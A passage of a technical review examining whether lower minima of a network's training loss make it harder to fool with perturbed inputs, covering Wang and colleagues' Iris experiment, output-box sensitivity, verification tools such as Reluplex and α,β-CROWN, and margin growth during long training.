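This reversal appears modest in the table. The lowest minimum was worse than average with 10% wrong labels, but better than average with 50%. For the less varied starting positions, it stayed within 0.003 of the average throughout. The spread of the test scores changed more consistently, growing about fivefold in the table. On MNIST, where Chitturi and colleagues could only sample the low minima, the standard deviation rose from 0.010 with correct labels to 0.024 with half of them wrong. Training loss thus became a less dependable guide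 for choosing a minimum, even where the lowest one remained a reasonable choice.

Chitturi and colleagues also tested sparsity directly, by fixing some connections at zero before training. When each hidden neuron kept its connections to both inputs but to only the two nearest of the four outputs, the landscape had more minima than the fully connected network's, and those minima did better on test data. When each hidden neuron kept only one input and one output, just two minima remained and both did poorly. Like the exclusive-or study, these results favour some sparsity, but Chitturi and colleagues measured accuracy on new data, not the response to perturbed inputs.

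### Deeper networks

Adding hidden layers greatly increased the number of minima. For the same three-atom problem with 1,000 training examples, Chitturi and colleagues found 122 minima with one hidden layer, 3,630 with two and 13,298 with three, although the networks had similar numbers of weights (74, 69 and 72). With only 100 training examples, they found 65,591 minima for two layers and 193,036 for three, and these searches were far from complete.

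The minima of the three-layer network also covered a wider range of losses than those of the two-layer one. If this holds for other deep networks, they offer a better test of the hypothesis than the MNIST network did, because their minima differ more in loss. But a search can find only a small fraction of the minima in such a landscape.

Verpoort, Lee and Wales (2020), in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, asked why simple training methods do not get trapped in minima with high loss and poor predictions. One such method is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few training examples at a time. If ordinary training seldom ends in a high minimum, confirming that high minima are more sensitive to adversarial inputs would change little about how people train networks.

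### A lower minimum with a steeper function

In a regression problem with a known global minimum, the lowest minimum was also the most sensitive. In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker studied a ReLU network with one input, five hidden layers of five neurons, and one output. They set its weights by hand so that its output was a smooth curve plus a rapid sawtooth wave, then trained networks of the same size to reproduce this output. A perfect fit was possible because the hand-set weights gave one.

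None of the 320,000 training runs found the global minimum. The trained networks reproduced the smooth curve but largely missed the sawtooth, with a typical mean squared error of about 0.0045. Paths from the global minimum to these solutions were nearly flat except for a steep drop close to the global minimum. Training would have had to start inside this narrow basin to reach the minimum, which was practically impossible with a random start.

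At the global minimum, a small step in the input can move the output up or down the full height of a tooth of the wave. The same step changes the output much less at the higher minima, so the lower minimum is more sensitive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Gamst and Walker designed the target to be hard to learn, and a network has to be steep to follow it correctly, so the result is weak evidence about how often the same thing happens in classification. But it rules out a general law that fitting the training data better makes a network less sensitive.

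### What the chemists mean by "robust"

Some researchers in this area call a network robust if it performs well on new data. Niroomand and colleagues expect flatter minima to be more robust in this sense. They argue that slightly different training data would move the minimum to slightly different weights, and that a network at a flat minimum would remain nearly optimal after this shift. For example, if the old weights are a distance of 0.1 from the new minimum, along a direction with a Hessian eigenvalue of 4, their loss is 0.02 above the loss at the new minimum. With an eigenvalue of 0.04, the difference is only 0.0002.

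An adversary changes the input and leaves the weights fixed, so a network can be robust in the chemists' sense and still be easy to attack.

*On Machine Learning Loss Landscapes*, Niroomand's 2023 doctoral thesis, compares conventional loss functions with appAUC, which approximates the AUC so that training can optimise it directly. Niroomand found that appAUC was more accurate but less robust, and therefore judged it inferior for real problems. The abstract does not define "robust", so the two meanings are easy to confuse, and this finding is not evidence about adversarial inputs. The thesis also compares different training objectives, while the hypothesis is about minima of the same objective.

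Niroomand and colleagues warned in their 2024 review that the correlation between loss and performance "must be viewed with caution", even for performance on new data. They consider the global minimum the best guess at the best weights, but not a guaranteed one. They see the same imperfect correlation in K-means, which sorts unlabelled data into groups and has no test set.

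## Measuring sensitivity, and how it differs from robustness

Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity by the volume of a box around a network's possible outputs. They computed it with tools from formal verification, which proves properties of software mathematically. A label changes only when another class's score overtakes the correct class's score, so a network with a large volume can still be robust, and one with a small volume can be easy to attack.

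### The volume of a box

Suppose an attacker may change every feature of an input x by up to ε. The outputs that the network can then give form a set with one dimension per class. In a ReLU network this set is generally not convex, and its exact volume is hard to compute. Wang and colleagues instead put a box around the set, with sides parallel to the axes, and use the volume of the box:

S(x) = (max y₁ − min y₁) × (max y₂ − min y₂) × … × (max yₘ − min yₘ)

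Each maximum and minimum covers all perturbations within the bound, and m is the number of classes. If perturbations can move three scores over ranges of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.04. Averaging S over the examples in a dataset gives one number for the network.

Because S is a product, it grows quickly with the number of classes. Doubling every range multiplies the volume by 8 with three classes and by 1,024 with ten.

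### Finding the sides of the box

An attack gives only a lower bound on an output's maximum. Wang and colleagues used one method that computes the maximum to within a small tolerance and another that quickly computes an upper bound.

A network with one input and one output is enough to compare them. Let the output be ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. The output is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its true range has length 1.

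The slow method uses Reluplex, a program by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017). A ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once we fix the state of every neuron, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, can handle it. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 3.8 × 10²² for the 75 hidden neurons in the network whose minima Wang and colleagues collected.

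Reluplex avoids trying most of these combinations. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and at first lets their values violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs variables outside their bounds and pairs that violate the rule. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive one only after repairing the same pair five times. It also tightens the variables' bounds as it goes, which can determine whether other neurons are active. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the states of the rest.

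Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can solve every instance in a reasonable time. They tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons. Reluplex proved one safety property for 41 of the networks, taking 2.7 hours on average, and ran out of time on the other four.

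Each Reluplex query returns yes or no, so Wang and colleagues found each end of a range by bisection. In the example above, they would ask whether the output can exceed 0.5 (yes), then 1.25 (no), then 0.875 (yes), and so on towards 1. Ten steps narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its starting width. With three classes and two ends per range, a single input takes 60 queries.

The fast method comes from Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Suppose a neuron's incoming value lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Wong and Kolter allow any pair of incoming value and output in the triangle with these three corners. This turns the search for a maximum into a linear program, which is much easier to solve, but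 it adds outputs that the real network cannot give. In the example, the first neuron's incoming value lies between −0.5 and 1.5. At x = 0.5 the neuron should output 1, but the triangle allows up to 1.125. The range of the network's output grows to [−0.125, 1.125], a length of 1.25.

Solving a linear program for every output and every training example would still take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound, although not always the best one. They obtain a feasible solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. This network has a free parameter α between 0 and 1 for each neuron that could be active or inactive, and they set α to u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best value. In the example, this gives the interval [−0.375, 1.375], which has length 1.75.

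These bounds are still much tighter than those from the simplest alternative, which bounds each layer in turn and assumes that its neurons can vary independently. For one small random network, Wong and Kolter found that an output varied between 1.81 and 1.85. Their bounds were close to this range, while the layer-by-layer bounds were −11.68 and 13.47.

The volume is the product of the ranges, so overestimates in the ranges multiply. If every range is 1.75 times too long, the volume is 5.4 times too large with three classes and about 269 times too large with ten.

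Wang and colleagues computed the sensitivity of nearly 200 minima with both Reluplex and the dual, and plotted the relative difference. It was small for most of the networks but had a large peak around the fiftieth, where the dual greatly overestimated the volume. They compared the minima using Reluplex and trained with the dual, which a laptop with a graphics processor can evaluate quickly for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

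The close agreement may not hold for other networks. Wong and Kolter found that their bounds were extremely tight for a network trained to be robust, but much looser for random and ordinarily trained ones. The dual bound can therefore exaggerate the difference in sensitivity between an ordinary network and a robust one.

### Why a small box does not make a network robust

The scale of the weights affects the volume but not the labels. Suppose, in an example not taken from Wang and colleagues, that a ReLU network has four layers of weights and three classes. We multiply all its weights by 1.1, and the biases in its first, second, third and fourth layers by 1.1, 1.1², 1.1³ and 1.1⁴ respectively. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, the first layer's output grows by a factor of 1.1, the second's by 1.1², and the three class scores by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46.

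Each side of the box grows by the same factor, so the volume grows by 1.1¹², or about 3.14. But the scores keep their order for every input, so exactly the same attacks succeed on the old and new networks. Two minima can therefore differ threefold in sensitivity and still be equally robust.

The volume also does not reflect whether scores move together. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 + t and 1 + t, and perturbations can move t between −1 and 1. The box has an area of 4, but the first class always leads by 1, so the label never changes. Suppose instead that the scores are 0.1 + t and 0, and t varies between −0.2 and 0.2. One side of the box has length zero, so the sensitivity is zero, but the label changes whenever t falls below −0.1.

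Wong and Kolter's test for robustness avoids this problem by bounding the differences between scores. For each wrong class, it computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus that class's score. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed perturbation can change the label, however large the box is.

The guarantee based on the margin and the Lipschitz constant also compares the movement of the scores with the distance between them. For a network with several classes, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, give the radius within which the label cannot change as

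margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores and both input and output use the l_p norm. For the l∞ norm, q is 1 and the radius is the margin divided by 2L. The 2 is there because a perturbation of size ε can lower the top score by Lε and raise another by Lε at the same time. The bound for a single signed score, given earlier, has no such factor because its constant already describes the difference. If all we know about a network is its Lipschitz constant, no larger radius is safe to claim, as *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows.

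Scaling leaves this radius unchanged. With a margin of 2 and an L of 10, the radius under the l∞ norm is 0.1. The scaling above raises the margin to 2.93 and L to 14.64, so the radius is still 0.1. Like L alone, the volume describes how far the scores can move but not how far they would have to move to change the prediction.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned the relation into a training method that enlarges the protected region around each example. The label is guaranteed to stay the same within that region, but Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is confidently wrong about an input, this guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. This is why robust error also counts inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack.

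### Training with a sensitivity penalty

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to have low sensitivity by adding S to the training objective with a weight of 10⁻⁶. Since this changes the objective, the results are evidence only about whether less sensitive networks are more robust.

The experiments used MNIST, with a perturbation bound of 5% of each pixel's range in the data. The first set compared four ways of training a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and one fully connected layer. The baseline used cross-entropy and the usual penalty on squared weights. Two established alternatives penalised the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, or the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The results on the test images were:

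| Training method | Clean error | Sensitivity | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.92% | 4.58 × 10¹² | 96.55% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 0.95% | 7.11 × 10¹³ | 97.53% |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.74% | 4.45 × 10⁷ | 71.73% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 2.26% | 5.53 × 10³ | 12.62% |

Here "adversarial error" is the share of images for which Wong and Kolter's test cannot rule out a successful attack. It is an upper bound on the robust error, not the success rate of an actual attack.

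The sensitivity penalty reduced the volume by a factor of more than 800 million, but the volume is a product of ten ranges. If all ten ranges were equal, each would have shrunk from about 18 to about 2.4, a factor of 8.

These results are the best evidence that the measure is useful. Ranking the four methods by sensitivity gives the same order as ranking them by adversarial error, and the method that reduced sensitivity the most also reduced adversarial error the most. The penalty cannot have worked only by making the scores smaller. Dividing all ten scores by 10 would cut the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰ but would not change the adversarial error, because the test depends only on the signs of the differences. However, the network trained with the penalty misclassified 134 more of the 10,000 unaltered test images than the baseline did.

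However, both numbers come from the same relaxation, so a network with loose bounds will score badly on both, even if few attacks on it would succeed. In Wong and Kolter's experiments, with an ε of 0.1, their test could not certify any MNIST images for an ordinarily trained network. The strongest attack they tried, which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss, succeeded on 81.68% of the images. For their robustly trained network, the test failed to certify 5.82% of the images and the attack succeeded on 4.11%. Wang and colleagues do not report error under attack. We therefore know that the robust error of the network with the sensitivity penalty is at most 12.62%, but not how far below 96.55% the baseline's true robust error is.

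The second set of experiments compared the penalty with Wong and Kolter's training method, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The network was smaller, with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, and the optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent. The test results were:

| Training method | Clean error | Sensitivity | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.38% | 1.27 × 10¹² | 91.23% |
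| Worst-case loss bound | 7.3% | 2.12 × 10⁵ | 14.54% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 3.25% | 8.65 × 10³ | 24.5% |

The sensitivity penalty gave a volume about 24 times smaller than Wong and Kolter's method, but an adversarial error ten percentage points higher. Ranking the methods by sensitivity therefore separates both from the baseline but puts the two in the wrong order of robustness. We would expect this if the margin also matters, because Wong and Kolter's objective rewards a network for keeping the correct class's score highest in the worst case, while the volume does not depend on which score is highest.

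The network with the sensitivity penalty was more accurate on unaltered images than the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second network overfitted, but an overfitted network should do worse on the test images than on the training images, and this one had a clean error of 7.3% on the test images and 8.02% on the training images. A poor training setup is a more likely reason, because Wong and Kolter had reached a clean error of 1.80% and a robust error bound of 5.82% with a larger network, a different optimiser and 100 passes through the data.

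Wang and colleagues trained each network only once. The random starting weights are unlikely to explain a fall from 97% to 13%. The ten-point gap between the two robust methods is less certain, and a different coefficient on the sensitivity term could also have changed it.

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) also shrinks the output set but measures its size differently. It encloses the outputs in a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments in different directions, which can represent scores that vary together. A zonotope's volume takes a lot of computation, so the method uses the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of all the segments. Unlike the volume of a box, the F-radius does not become zero when just one score is constant. But it still grows when all the scores are scaled up, so it does not measure robustness on its own either.

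### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

Exact methods have become much faster since Reluplex. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, describes how leading verifiers now combine fast linear bounds with branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes loose bounds like Wong and Kolter's. If these are inconclusive, it splits the problem, either by dividing the set of inputs or by fixing one neuron as active or inactive, and computes new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one.

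In the one-input example, a single split on the second neuron is enough to find the true range. If that neuron is active, x is at least 0.5, so the first neuron is also active and the output is 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and the output is ReLU(x + 0.5), which lies between 0 and 1.

An annual competition tracks the progress of these tools. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the next one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of α instead of fixing them in advance, and processes many parts of a split problem at once on a graphics processor. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with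 a limit of 116 seconds for each. Some of these problems had originally taken days or never finished.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems within 100 seconds each, more than any other tool. Its own team had proposed these problems and left out the images that were easiest to verify. On six networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each. On a selection of 60 questions from these networks, weighted towards the hard ones, it solved 38, more than any other tool. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) still describes a trade-off between handling large networks and always reaching an answer. The paper's own verifier can stop once its upper and lower bounds on the worst case are close enough.

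Even "exact" verification tools can give wrong answers, because they calculate with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex's safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct answers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

Researchers now have little reason to rely on the volume for networks as small as the one Wang and colleagues surveyed, which has 75 hidden neurons, a quarter as many as an ACAS Xu network. For each of the 763 minima and each of the 150 flowers in the dataset, they could check directly whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. That would take 114,450 checks for each perturbation bound, or about 32 hours of computing at one second per check.

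## The Iris experiment and its confounders

The only known direct test of the hypothesis uses Iris, a dataset that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It contains the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species: *setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*. Wang and colleagues collected minima of one network that predicts the species, then compared each minimum's energy with its sensitivity.

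### The survey and its result

The network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons each, and three outputs. If every neuron had a bias, the network had 1,503 parameters, about ten per flower. The penalty coefficient λ was 0.001. The search used L-BFGS, basin-hopping and eigenvector-following, and found 763 minima with different energies in 20 hours on a single-processor laptop.

Each feature's perturbation bound was 5%, 10% or 20% of its range in the dataset. Petal length, for example, runs from 1.0 to 6.9 cm, so a 10% bound allows a change of up to 0.59 cm in either direction. Wang and colleagues used Reluplex to find the sides of the output box for each flower, then averaged the boxes' volumes to get one sensitivity per network.

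In a plot of this average against energy for the 10% bound, networks at lower minima tended to be less sensitive. The average over 30 flowers was very close to the average over all 150, which suggests that 30 flowers are enough to estimate one network's sensitivity. But this agreement doesn't independently confirm the trend, because both averages come from the same 763 networks.

The plot is the only evidence. Wang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and do not describe the results for the 5% and 20% bounds. They also do not report keeping any flowers out of training or attacking any of the minima. The size of the correlation matters because, with 763 independent points, a correlation of 0.1 would pass the usual 5% significance test, although energy would then explain only 1% of the variation in sensitivity. In fact, the minima are not independent, because the search finds new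 ones by starting from old ones.

The perturbations are also large for this dataset. The average *versicolor* has petals 4.26 cm long and 1.33 cm wide, and the average *virginica* has petals 5.55 cm long and 2.03 cm wide. With a 20% bound, an attacker could give the average *versicolor* the sepals of the average *virginica*, and petals 0.11 cm shorter and 0.22 cm narrower than the *virginica* average. A good classifier should change its answer for such a flower. With a 10% bound, the attacker can still cover 46% of the difference in petal length and 34% of the difference in petal width. A classifier therefore needs some sensitivity to tell the two species apart, and the volume does not distinguish this sensitivity from the harmful kind.

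### Two versions of the claim

Wang and colleagues released their paper on 27 October 2018 and revised it on 4 December. In the October version, they describe the plot as showing "a tendency" and infer that networks at lower minima "possibly" resist perturbations better. They are much firmer in that version's conclusion, where they say the study has "demonstrated" a "direct correlation" between sensitivity and energy.

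The abstract of the December version offers "empirical evidence indicating" that networks at lower minima "tend to be more robust". This wording is more cautious about the strength of the relationship, but it refers to robustness when the experiment measured sensitivity. The abstract later defines its estimate of robustness as the inverse of sensitivity, but a reader who misses the definition could easily assume that someone had attacked the 763 networks and found those at lower minima harder to fool.

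### Smaller weights at lower minima

The lower minima may have been less sensitive because their weights were smaller. The derivation below predicts that energy and weight size often decrease together. It is this report's own analysis of the training objective, not a finding of the paper.

Take a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every score by c to the power L, and the squared weight norm ‖W‖² by c². The training objective then becomes

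E(cW) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(c^L · f_W(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λc²‖W‖²

If W is a minimum, no value of c close to 1 can give a lower objective, so the derivative with respect to c is zero at c = 1:

L · (1/N) Σ ∇ℓᵢ · f_W(xᵢ) + 2λ‖W‖² = 0

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for example i. Rearranging gives

λ‖W‖² = (L/2) · (1/N) Σ (−∇ℓᵢ · f_W(xᵢ))

The left side is the weight penalty, so the scores and their losses completely determine how large the penalty is at a minimum.

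For the cross-entropy, the term in brackets is the sum, over the wrong classes, of the probability the network gives each class times the correct class's lead over it. If the network fits an example well, the total probability of the wrong classes is about equal to the loss, so the term is roughly the margin times the loss. The Iris network has four layers of weights, so the penalty is about twice the margin times the clean loss.

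Suppose that the correct species leads both of the others by the same margin for every flower. The equation then gives, for λ = 0.001:

| Margin | Clean loss | Penalty | Energy | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.283 | 0.319 | 283 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.146 | 133 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 59 |

The clean loss and the penalty fall together, and the penalty makes up about nine tenths of the energy, so ranking networks at minima like these by energy is almost the same as ranking them by the size of their weights.

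Smaller weights reduce the maximum size of the output box. Scaling one layer at a time gives a similar equation for each layer, which shows that all four layers have the same squared norm, ‖W‖²/4, at any minimum of the training objective. No layer can stretch a change in its input by more than the layer's norm, so the whole network can stretch a change by at most (‖W‖²/4)². This limit falls from about 1,105 to 219 between the minima with margins of 5 and 6. The box has three sides, so the corresponding limit on its volume falls by a factor of about 128. The actual volumes could differ by much less, since the limit is usually far above the actual value.

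This does not necessarily count against the hypothesis. In the table, the margin grows as the weights shrink, so the network can provably withstand a perturbation about six times as large. Lower minima could then be more robust because their weights are smaller. But the benefit would come from the weight penalty, and we would have no reason to expect it among minima of an objective without one. Penalising the weights directly would also be simpler than searching for lower minima.

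The argument has several limits. Real margins vary between flowers, and the few hardest flowers can account for most of the loss. A misclassified flower adds to the clean loss, but its term in the equation is usually negative and so reduces the penalty. A network that fits the data badly can therefore have a high loss and small weights. Even with equal margins, the penalty and the clean loss fall together only when the margin exceeds about 1.46. Below that, a better fit requires larger weights.

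Biases change the equation only slightly. If the penalty includes them, we count the squared biases of the first layer once, those of the second layer twice, and so on. Otherwise, the equation holds for the weights alone.

The equation holds even where a ReLU has no derivative, because multiplying by a positive number never switches a neuron on or off. It therefore also provides a check on the search. If the two sides differ noticeably for one of the 763 networks, that network is not at a minimum. The check can't distinguish a minimum from a saddle, because the equation holds at every stationary point.

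The networks in the survey would be enough to test whether weight size explains the Iris trend, but Wang and colleagues report only the energy of each minimum, not how much of it came from the penalty.

### Badly fitted minima

A few very poor networks could produce a strong trend on their own. Suppose 700 minima have energies around 0.10 and sensitivities around 1, while the other 63 have energies around 0.50 and sensitivities around 3. Even if energy and sensitivity were unrelated within each group, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.5, the correlation across all 763 minima would be about 0.73.

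If the 63 high minima misclassified many of the training flowers, a trend like this would show only that failed networks are more sensitive than successful ones. It would not help anyone choose between two networks that both fit the data well. Wang and colleagues do not report the training error of each minimum, which would show whether this happened.

Research on other deep networks makes this concern more plausible. Verpoort and colleagues found that deep networks with little training data have loss landscapes with many minima of similar loss and low barriers between them. The Iris network has three hidden layers and at most 150 training examples. If its landscape is similar, most of its minima should have similar clean losses, and the few much higher ones would strongly influence any line fitted through the plot.

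Poor networks could also hide a real trend. A network with all its weights at zero has zero sensitivity and, with three species, an energy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Minima close to it would have the smallest boxes and lie at the top of the energy range, opposite to the pattern Wang and colleagues saw.

### Doubts about the sample of minima

Wang and colleagues sampled the minima only to get "a qualitative picture", and they note that the search may miss some. It probably missed most, since the much smaller three-layer network for the three-atom problem had at least 193,036 minima, although that network used a different activation function.

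Any minima the search missed matter most if they differ from those in the sample. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* gives an example, a steep global minimum that training never reached. Most of the local minima were between 9.5 and 10.5 away from it. In a space of 136 weights, the shell between those distances has about 10¹³⁹ times the volume of a ball of radius 1 around the global minimum, which explains why random starts failed to reach it. If the Iris landscape contains low, narrow minima whose networks compute steep functions, those networks contradict the trend, and the search could easily have missed them.

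Basin-hopping is better than random starts at reaching low minima, but it also revisits the region it is already in. The searches from saddles then add minima that neighbour those already found. The plot could therefore include many members of one large group of related networks and none from an equally large group elsewhere in the landscape.

The ReLU activation can also leave the Hessian undefined at a minimum. If a neuron is inactive for every training flower, it has no effect on the loss, so the penalty drives its weights to zero. Its incoming value is then exactly zero for every input, the point where the ReLU bends and has no second derivative. Many minima in the exclusive-or survey had such disconnected neurons, and the Iris network could well have them too, since it has 75 hidden neurons for a fairly easy problem.

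Wang and colleagues dealt with this by using a constant wherever the Hessian was singular. This lets the program continue, but it does not show that every point in the database is a minimum. Some could be saddles, from which further training would have reached a lower energy. The smooth replacement for ReLU from *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* would allow a proper check of whether they are minima.

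Keeping only minima with different energies reliably removes duplicates only if the searches converge precisely. Two searches that stop slightly short of the same minimum can end at slightly different energies, and the database may then contain one network twice. Duplicates would make the plot look better supported than it is, though they would not create a trend by themselves.

All these results also come from one architecture, one value of λ and one very small dataset. Iris has only four features, so it is a poor guide to images, where an attacker can combine tiny changes to hundreds of pixels.

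### Sensitivity during ordinary training

Wang and colleagues also tracked the sensitivity of Iris networks during several ordinary training runs. It changed from one pass through the data to the next "without any clear pattern or trend". They concluded that minimising the cross-entropy with a weight penalty does not guarantee a less sensitive network, and gave this as the reason for adding a sensitivity term to the objective.

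This observation is about successive points of the same run, so it and the trend across minima can both be true. A network with small random starting weights gives every flower similar scores. It has to become steeper in some places to separate the species, and it may later become flatter in others. The scaling equation does not restrict these changes, because the derivative with respect to c is zero only at a stationary point.

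The October version gives a similar example from MNIST. Sensitivity rose during training even in the run that penalised it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small coefficient on the sensitivity term.

The irregular curves limit the practical value of the Iris trend. Someone training a single network cannot infer from its falling loss that its sensitivity is also falling. To use the trend, they would have to train several networks to convergence and choose the one with the lowest energy. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this works. The final energies and sensitivities of their training runs would have been a useful start, since they come from the kind of training people use in practice.

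### Replications and related work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Iris experiment, and Wang and colleagues do not appear to have tested the claim again. The later surveys of small networks did not measure how the networks respond to perturbed inputs.

Recent theoretical work has focused on how flat minima are rather than how low they are. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* derives a formula for flatness in the penultimate layer and uses it to bound how much the loss can change when the input changes. The paper concludes that flatness implies local but not global robustness. This neither confirms nor refutes the Iris result, because a low minimum can be flat or sharp.

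An earlier and much larger study, *Sensitivity and Generalization* (2018), examined thousands of fully connected networks with various architectures and optimisers on four image datasets. It measured sensitivity by the norm of the Jacobian, which correlated well with performance on new data. The networks differed in many ways besides their training loss, so the study does not isolate the effect of a minimum's height.

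### Controls for a repeat

A repeat of the experiment should first split the energy of each minimum into clean loss and penalty, then plot sensitivity against each. If sensitivity follows the penalty but not the clean loss, weight size is the likely explanation. But the plot may not settle the question, because clean loss and penalty can fall together so closely that no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

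Fixing the weight norm would avoid this problem. If every network trained with the same ‖W‖ and no penalty in the objective, a lower energy would mean only a better fit. In a network without biases, a lower minimum would tend to have larger margins for the same size of weights, so a positive result would be more informative than the original one. Researchers could repeat the survey at several values of the norm to see whether any trend persists.

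The repeat should also measure robustness directly, using a modern verifier and bisection on ε to find the smallest perturbation that changes each flower's label. Bounds well below 10% would suit *versicolor* and *virginica* better, because their measurements overlap. The main comparison should include only minima with the same training error, to exclude the effect of failed networks.

The Iris dataset has only 150 flowers. If 50 are kept for testing, each one changes the robust error by 2 percentage points, and a robust error of 20% has a standard error of 5.7 points. A larger dataset would make the estimates more precise. Repeating the experiment with other splits of the data would also help, but each split creates a different training objective with its own minima, so researchers have to compare energy and robustness within each split before combining the results.

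Using tanh in the network would make the Hessian reliable. The scaling equation would no longer hold exactly, but the fixed-norm version of the experiment would still work. Running several independent searches would show whether the trend depends on where the search began, and resampling whole searches instead of single minima would give a more realistic margin of error. The sample should also include networks trained in the ordinary way from random starting weights.

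Some of the material for a repeat already exists. *Research data supporting "Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks"* archives the input files and datasets that Verpoort and colleagues used for their landscapes. Two of the three datasets come from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers could regenerate these landscapes and measure how robust their minima are, which would test the hypothesis on networks that nobody chose with adversarial inputs in mind.

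## Lowering the loss by training longer

Every minimum in the Iris survey had finite weights because the objective penalized large weights. Without such a penalty, the objective has no minimum if the network can fit every training label. The loss keeps falling as long as training continues, so a network with a lower loss is one from later in the same run. In some experiments, later networks were harder to attack. But there are also proofs that such a run can end at a network that is easy to attack, even when a much more robust one would fit the same data.

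### Why there is no minimum

Scaling the weights in every layer of a four-layer ReLU network by 1.1, as in the earlier example, raises a margin of 2 to 2.93. With two classes, this lowers the cross-entropy from 0.127 to 0.052. The same scaling lowers the loss of any such network that classifies every training example correctly, so repeating it brings the loss closer to zero without ever reaching it.

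The scaling equation from the Iris analysis leads to the same conclusion. Without a penalty, it requires the average of −∇ℓᵢ · f_W(xᵢ) to be zero, but this term is positive for every correctly classified example.

During long training, the weights grow without limit while their direction, meaning their sizes relative to each other, settles. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing the label the network assigns to any input. Robustness depends on the direction of the weights, so a falling loss does not by itself make a network more robust.

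The direction of the weights settles because the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate training. The cross-entropy of a well-fitted example is roughly exp(−margin), and its gradient shrinks at about the same rate. An example with a margin of 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 20. Training mostly raises the smallest margins, and as the weights grow, each step changes their direction less.

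The weights grow very slowly as training continues. Lyu and Li (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that an L-layer network's weight norm grows in proportion to (ln t)^(1/L), where t is the training time. The loss falls slightly faster than 1/t. Ignoring constants, a four-layer network that has trained for 10,000 steps would need about 10⁶⁴ steps to double its weight norm.

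### The normalised margin

To compare networks with different directions, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin on the training data by ‖W‖^L. Scaling does not affect this normalised margin. They prove that it tends to increase as the loss falls, under four conditions:

- Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks satisfy this if they have biases only in the first layer.
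- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
- At some point the training loss falls below a threshold that guarantees that every training label is right.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof also covers ordinary gradient descent, but only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU.

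The actual normalised margin can dip for short periods, so the theorem is about a smoothed version. For the exponential loss exp(−margin), summed over the training examples, this is

ln(1 / total loss) / ‖W‖^L

After the threshold, the smoothed margin never decreases. It differs from the normalised margin by at most ln N / ‖W‖^L for N examples, and this gap shrinks to zero as the weights grow.

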